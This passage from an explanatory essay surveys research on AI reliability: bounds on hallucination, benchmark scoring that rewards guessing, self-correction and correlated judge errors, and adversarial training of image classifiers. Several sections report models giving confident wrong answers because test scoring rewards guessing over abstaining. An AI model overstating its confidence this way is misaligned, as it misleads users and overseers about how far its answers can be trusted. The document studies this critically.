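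$$\text{share of errors generated}\ \ge\ 2\times(\text{judge's error rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and their total probability in the training text. It is a much weaker measure of miscalibration than the expected calibration error, because it uses only one threshold.

Suppose the judge accepts 30% of the errors and rejects 10% of the valid statements, so its error rate on the mixed list is 20%. The proof then goes as follows:

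1. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$. Those 30% of all errors together have a probability of more than 30%.
2. The judge rejects 10% of the training text. Up to the difference $\delta$, the model must therefore also give a probability of 10% to rejected statements.
3. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones among them can account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest must belong to rejected errors.
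4. The model therefore generates an error at least 40% of the time, minus $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$.

For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is only about 0.5%, because a question about one person's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones.

A judge will do badly on facts that follow no pattern and that it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues measure how common such facts are with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a text occur only once, many others probably don't occur at all. With a singleton rate of 20%, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts a correction of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples, as well as small terms for $\delta$ and the number of wrong dates. With a million examples,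 the correction is 12 percentage points, which weakens the bound considerably, but with 100 million it is only 1.5 points.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid statements is in some sense harder than judging them. This is consistent with the earlier theorem on exit flags, that checking a solution can be harder than finding it, because that theorem concerns a checker that has to be right about every answer of a solver, while the judge here only has to do well on average against random errors. A good judge of random errors may still miss the model's own, and the judge in the proof accepts exactly those errors that the model is most likely to generate.

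The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program can avoid it by looking up stored answers and saying "I don't know" when it has none, much like the rote memoriser described earlier. But such a program models ordinary text poorly, so $\delta$ is large. Post-training could in principle move a chatbot towards answering this way.

*Innovation* (2026) points to a weakness in the 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala on which this work builds. In that theory, a fact is whatever the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise models' error rates further.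 The singleton rate can't measure this effect because a popular myth may appear in the text thousands of times.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that post-training hasn't removed hallucinations because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model gets the best expected score by always guessing. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

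They propose that every question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering at the 50% threshold and loses 0.6 at the 75% threshold. Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar deductions.

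Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that one model can score best at every threshold by answering less often as the penalty for wrong answers rises.

The proof about guessing is sound but trivial, and the claim that benchmark scores perpetuate hallucinations is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A scoring rule also can't give a model information it lacks, as two of the invented classifiers from the first section show. Flat and Inflated each get 80 of 100 photographs right. Flat's confidence is always 80%, so at the 75% threshold it answers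 everything and scores $80-20\times3=20$ points, and at the 90% threshold it always abstains and scores 0. Once an engineer has corrected its confidence scores, Inflated answers only the 80 photographs it gets right and scores 80 points at both thresholds.

### What models learn when they learn to predict their own accuracy

If a model has no good signal of its errors, training might provide one. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the models had learned. All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Most had 3 to 9 billion parameters.

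The questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so that a wrong answer would reflect missing knowledge and not a slip in a long calculation. Yax and colleagues read off the probability of each option and computed two numbers. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong:

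$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\ln p_j$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ the probability of option $j$. With four options, the two numbers can differ completely:

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% for the right option, 1% for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% for each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% for one wrong option, 1% for each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

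Each model then learned to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. The training fitted a probe and adjusted a small set of extra weights inside the network. Training and test questions came from different topics. In medicine, for example, the models trained on 18 fields, such as surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on eye diseases, skin diseases and physiology.

Before training, the percentages the models stated were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from stated percentages and the second from a probe, but every model improved on every dataset.

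The average hides two different patterns. These are the correlations between the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the two quantities:

| Test questions (four options) | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model's predictions of its own accuracy followed its consistency more closely than its actual accuracy, although the training had rewarded only accuracy. A plot of predicted against true accuracy was U-shaped. Predictions were high for questions the model reliably answered correctly, and also for many on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from blind guessing, even though its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

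Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and on easy additions and subtractions. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, the predictions also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions followed consistency more and accuracy less as the distance from the training questions grew, with a correlation of 0.49.

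The order in which the two abilities appeared supports this interpretation. On medicine and academic subjects, the models' predictions first began to track how consistent their answers were, on both training questions and new ones. The predictions began to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular material, but this knowledge didn't carry over to other topics.

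The probe sat at the end of the network, where the answer probabilities form, so it might only have picked up those probabilities. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with a probe in the middle of the network. Its predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly vanished.

The experiment tested small models at reduced numerical precision, and they answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Larger models might do better, and a model that reasons step by step has more chances to notice a mistake.

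### Errors that come out the same every time

A correlation of 0.73 makes the signal a useful warning. Models often give inconsistent answers when they don't know something, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, so a signal that tracks consistency will catch many of these errors, but it will miss those the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model, because it may learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a truth, and both can produce the same internal signal.

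All four ways of measuring confidence can fail when a model has learned something false. If it has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then "Sydney" has a high token probability, repeated answers agree, and the model will probably state a high confidence. A probe may detect the error if its training questions included similar ones, but otherwise it is also likely to track whether the model's answers are consistent rather than whether they are correct.

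Abstaining when answers vary can't remove the errors a model makes consistently. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, several times each. It always gives the right answer to 70, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and varies its answers to the other 20. If it abstains on those 20, it answers 80 questions and gets 10 of them wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. A stricter consistency threshold won't lower that rate, because the 10 wrong answers are as consistent as the 70 right ones.

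People may have the same weakness. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they had seen reflected their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

### Radiologists and chatbots on the same test

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India compared AI models with radiologists on a test it built from difficult scans, called Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE. The first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), had 50 cases and measured only whether the diagnosis was right. Radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model had reached 51%, compared with 45% for trainees.

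RadLE 2.0 (2026) also tests whether a model leaves a case to a doctor when it should. It gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero.

The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. These figures come from The Decoder's press report *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The lab has announced a full paper.

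Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists, but it ranked below Fable 5 when scores took confidence into account. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

If lower confidence reduces the possible gain and loss equally, as seems likely, the scoring would reward a model for deciding well whether to answer, but not for honestly reporting how sure it is. Suppose a model gains or loses 10 points at full confidence and 5 at medium confidence. With a 60% chance of being right, it would average $6-4=2$ points at full confidence and $3-2=1$ at medium confidence. Its best strategy is therefore to claim full confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 50% and abstain whenever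 it is below.

### Knowing more or abstaining more

A model can score better on tests like this by getting more answers right or by abstaining more often. A common measure, the hallucination rate, can obscure which happened. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, this rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't right. Each of the invented systems in this table receives the same 100 questions.

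| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers given | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 44% | 10 |
| Knows more | 65 | 33 | 2 | 94% | 34% | 32 |
| Abstains at random | 25 | 20 | 55 | 27% | 44% | 5 |
| Abstains when likely to be wrong | 46 | 14 | 40 | 26% | 23% | 32 |

The system that has more knowledge makes fewer errors than the original, but its hallucination rate rises because it hardly ever abstains on the questions it can't answer. The system that abstains at random can't detect which of its answers are wrong, yet its hallucination rate falls by two thirds. To tell whether a model can detect its errors, we also need its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and the error rate among those answers.

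The main change in xAI's Grok 4.5 is that it has more knowledge than its predecessor, but The Decoder reports that it also hallucinates significantly more because it is more confident in its wrong answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 nearly halved its hallucination rate by more often refusing to answer.

The website Live in the Future gives second-hand AA-Omniscience figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. By the definition above, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%. The website also lists hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so leading models of the same period differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

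RadLE 2.0 provides some evidence that Muse Spark 1.1's abstentions weren't random. The model came first on the test's handover index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. A model that abstained at random would answer fewer cases without becoming more reliable.

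## Can a model correct its mistakes by checking its own work?

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" takes almost no effort and might lead it to correct some of its errors. For this to work, the model has to find its errors and fix them without changing its correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 100 of them wrong, and then checks all its answers:

| | Flagged as wrong | Not flagged | Total |
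|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The check is correct on 870 of the 1,000 answers, but only 60 of its 150 flags, or 40%, point to real errors, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. The model then revises the flagged answers. If it fixes half of the 60 errors but spoils a third of the 90 right answers, it gains 30 right answers and loses 30, so the total stays at 900.

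Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If $A$ is the accuracy before revision, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

$$(1-A)\,R-A\,H$$

In the example, $R$ is 30% and $H$ is 3.3%. At these rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 13 percentage points, and one that starts at 99% loses 3. The more accurate a model already is, the fewer false alarms its checker must raise for checking to improve accuracy.

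### The experiments of 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

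Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model never revised a right answer, so revision couldn't lower its score. When Huang and colleagues used the same method, GPT-4's score on the arithmetic problems rose to 97.5%. Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with fixed requirements, revision raised the score from 53 to 61. When the first prompt explained the requirements properly, the model scored 82 before revision and 75 after it.

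Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. They then asked five models to identify that step or report that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best and was right 53% of the time, although the tasks were as simple as sorting words alphabetically, and people without special training almost always agreed on where the mistake was.

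PaLM 2 did much better when Tyen and colleagues told it which step was wrong. It rewrote that step, continued from there, and corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. It made at most 11% of the right answers wrong. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes was the bottleneck. Even with this help, whether the procedure improved accuracy depended on how accurate the model was to begin with. For one task, they calculated that it would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

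A model can also fix an error without finding it, by solving the problem again. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which includes models as old as GPT-3.5, a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. When it first guessed where the error was and then received that guess as a hint, it corrected only 13%, perhaps because a wrong hint is worse than none.

### What reasoning models changed

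Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason at length before they answer. The training rewards correct final answers, and the resulting reasoning often contains the word "Wait" followed by a correction.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined how much this matters by comparing a model's response to the same error in two places. He put a false statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. He defined the blind spot as

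$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when the errors are its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Among 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because these models corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else.

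In reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative. On arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a blind spot of 97%, compared with 13% for a version that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 chains of reasoning, many of which included corrections. Tsui attributes the difference to the training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of reasoning examples, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

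Models without reasoning training could often correct themselves too, if something prompted them to. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced their blind spot by 89% on average. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 12% to 87%, about the same as in its reasoning mode.

Those figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. Every reply in these tests contained an error, so the tests didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The errors were also mostly planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest.

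Other experiments find that models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested three models on advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved nearly everything, whichever model had written it.

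### When a second look helps

Self-correction works much better if the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tried it on five recent models. One of their tests, SAT, asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding one is hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list, so the answer is its own certificate. Here are some of their results, with all figures as percentages of the questions:

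| Test and model | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Difficult reasoning with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

The last row shows a small gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 16% of its wrong answers. Its score rose because most of its first answers were wrong. On an easier test, the same two rates could sharply lower its score.

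Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models is less encouraging. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on puzzles about cause and effect. One reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, initially solved 1,220 of 1,319 arithmetic problems. When revising, it corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 right answers wrong, though a length limit had cut off many of its chains of reasoning.

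Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43% on the arithmetic problems. But 17% is very low for school arithmetic, so the second attempt may mainly have made up for a bad first one, as in the writing task.

Zhang also trained a filter to decide which answers to revise, using signs of confidence like those in the previous section. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86%. For another model on the causal puzzles, revising every answer would have raised accuracy by 28 points, but with the filter there was no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

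I think the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now too sweeping. Recent models do correct some of their mistakes without help, and reasoning models often do so before they give an answer, which leaves less for a separate check to catch. Training can improve checking further. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions also became better at judging other models' work. But on difficult questions whose answers can't be tested quickly, rechecking can still introduce about as many mistakes as it fixes.

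### Why a second opinion may be the same opinion

If a model judges its own errors too leniently, we could use a different model to check its work. This helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

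To see what this costs, take a checker that misses 40% of errors, like the one at the start of this section, and add a second checker that is just as good. If $p$ is the share of errors that each misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a share of

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Errors both miss, out of 100 | Extra errors the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
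| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.21 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.39 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.56 | 29 | 11 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

The second checker also adds false alarms. If the two checkers' false alarms are independent and we revise every answer that either one flags, the number of right answers at risk rises from 90 to 171.

The three middle correlations were measured, but across all of the models' errors as judges, not only the errors they failed to catch. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. These three were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

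Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For $n$ judges, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For the three leading models, this gives $3/2.12$, or about 1.4. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not directly predict accuracy. Three independent judges who were each 92% accurate would reach about 98% by majority vote, but these three reached only 93.3%.

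*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never be wrong. People also disagreed on some of the questions, so a few of the shared answers counted as errors may be defensible readings.

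Similar training data are a likely cause of the shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues say their experiment can't identify the cause. Using models from different companies didn't help, since leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models did with one another. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone.

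Varying the kind of check may help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of different kinds caught 56.7% of the errors that researchers planted in code and documents, compared with 42.7% for two reviews of the same kind. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and used one of the better combinations, so the typical advantage may be smaller.

### Tests and evidence from outside

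An outside check can use information that the model doesn't have. For example, a test can run a computer program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Suppose such tests catch the same 60 errors that the checker at the start caught, but never flag a right answer. Revision then repairs 30 answers and spoils none, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The tests can also run again after every attempt. If each attempt repairs half of the remaining errors, three attempts repair about 52 of the 60.

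Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. A sorting program may sort every list in the tests but fail on a list with repeated numbers. If the model writes its own tests, it can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests.

Retrieved documents can expose errors that a model makes every time, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. But a document may be wrong, or may describe a different person with the same name. The model may also fail to compare its answer with the text properly. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggle to locate the mistake in a student's solution even when they can see a correct solution.

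### The 722 manuscripts

A proof in a formal language such as Lean allows a much stricter check, because a computer can verify every step. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds or on whether the checker shares the author's blind spots.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

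The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, adds that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit and had published about half of the results without full verification. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers are therefore weak evidence of the true error rate.

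Asking another model can't establish whether a result is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and getting the reply that at least one of the best-known results was "a serious hallucination". Only an expert review or a formal proof could show whether that reply was correct.

Formally checking a proof can be quick compared with finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

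But Lean only checks that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, not that it means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose a theorem is about all numbers with a certain property, and an error in the formal definition means that no number has it. The formal theorem is then true because no number could be a counterexample, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

The model may also translate its own proof into Lean. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying of ten earlier results that "the model formalized each argument". If the model misunderstood the problem, it could make the same mistake in the manuscript and the formal version. A mathematician who understands the problem therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original, which is usually far less work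 than checking the whole proof.

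## How far can instability be reduced or ruled out?

Developers can try to prevent the wrong answers that small perturbations cause, instead of looking for them afterwards. They can train a network on perturbed inputs, which makes it more stable in tests, or they can prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes a particular answer.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with their one-step attack, lowers the loss on the most harmful version of each example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

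$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The maximum is the worst loss that any perturbation $\delta$ up to size $\epsilon$ can cause on example $i$. The minimum is over the network's weights $\theta$. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it during training:

1. Add a small random perturbation to a training image.
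2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change that exceeds $\epsilon$.
3. Repeat step 2 several times, typically ten for CIFAR-10.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, with the original label.

The attack adds a lot of computation to training. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), each weight update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training.

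Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, as we would expect if the network has to give up predictive but fragile features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For limits on the change per pixel, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it was 17.5 points. Only two of the robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. Bunzel had to use a related design for the comparison in about half of the cases, but the exact matches alone show similar losses. He complains that papers on robust networks rarely mention an ordinary network's accuracy, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost.

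Training against one kind of perturbation protects only partly against others. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network on changes of up to 4/255 per pixel and then tested it on three kinds:

| Perturbation of ImageNet photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Up to 4/255 per pixel value | 71.0% |
| Euclidean norm of up to 2 | 70.4% |
| Changes that add up to at most 75 | 46.7% |

The last kind lets an attacker turn 75 pixel values from black to white without changing the rest, which the training never allowed. Earlier networks trained in the same way did much worse on it, reaching at most 33.8%.

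### The best scores so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks' robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In late 2020, its CIFAR-10 list included an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Accuracy under attack was 44.04% for an adversarially trained network from 2018 and 65.87% for the top-ranked network.

These are the best results for which both accuracies are available:

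| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Same network, clean images | Best ordinary network, clean images | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | Leader in Bunzel's July 2026 study |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% | Wang and colleagues, January 2024 |

Out of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the leading network gets about 6 wrong without any attack. It gets another 18 right, but AutoAttack can make it misclassify them with changes of at most 3% of the brightness range. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows aren't comparable, because the ImageNet test allows only half as large a change.

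Progress seems to have slowed. None of the 98 networks in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison dates from after 2024. On ImageNet, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, about half a percentage point more than Wang and colleagues.

Many other proposed defences failed when evaluators tested them in ways that took the defence into account.

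### Would larger models and more data close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger models and more data could take CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images, which other networks had generated, and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial images of ideal quality, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

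where $L$ is the loss (which here covers both clean and attacked images), $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Reaching human-level robustness by size alone is impractical. Their best network reached 74% after more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching humans would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which would keep 25,000 leading AI chips of 2024 running for 3,000 years. Better training methods could lower that figure, but the formula can't predict those improvements.

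Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some of the remaining errors aren't caused by a flaw in the network. When they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, the people often disagreed with the official label too. In one case, a picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels, so people would also score only about 90%. These changes aren't perturbations in the sense used here, because they alter the correct answer, and a network that gives the new correct answer is marked wrong.

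If these estimates are correct, we should compare the record of 75% with a ceiling of about 90%. But the human study was small, and the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks actually trained. Both figures are near 90%, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off in robust accuracy. They raised the record from 59.6% to 71.0% with a network of a billion parameters and a dataset of over a billion images, using about 15 times as much computing as the previous best. To limit the computing needed, they trained first on shrunken images with a one- or two-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. Clean accuracy rose too, so a larger model with more data can improve both. Without more data, a larger network helped only up to a point. On the standard 1.3 million ImageNet images, their 'large' network reached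 55% robust accuracy against 53% for the 'base' one, measured with a simpler attack than AutoAttack, but the 'huge' network did no better than the large one. When both trained on a dataset ten times as large, the huge network scored 2.2 points higher.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a study of 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, found that robustness grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 100 million images to a billion therefore improves robustness about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. The study tested random changes, masks, corruptions and style changes, so the result may not hold for worst-case perturbations.

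Artificially generated training images could also inflate scores on the leaderboard. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether these images resemble the test images so closely that they give some networks an unfair advantage.

### Certifying an answer by adding noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's answer to a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network's answer is correct and has a certificate. True robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and no higher than the accuracy measured in tests with known attacks.

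FIRENETs have a guarantee of this kind for reconstructing scans. For classifiers, the most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which works with any network because it only looks at the labels:

1. The operator chooses a noise level $\sigma$ and makes many copies of the input, each with its own random noise. The noise in every pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
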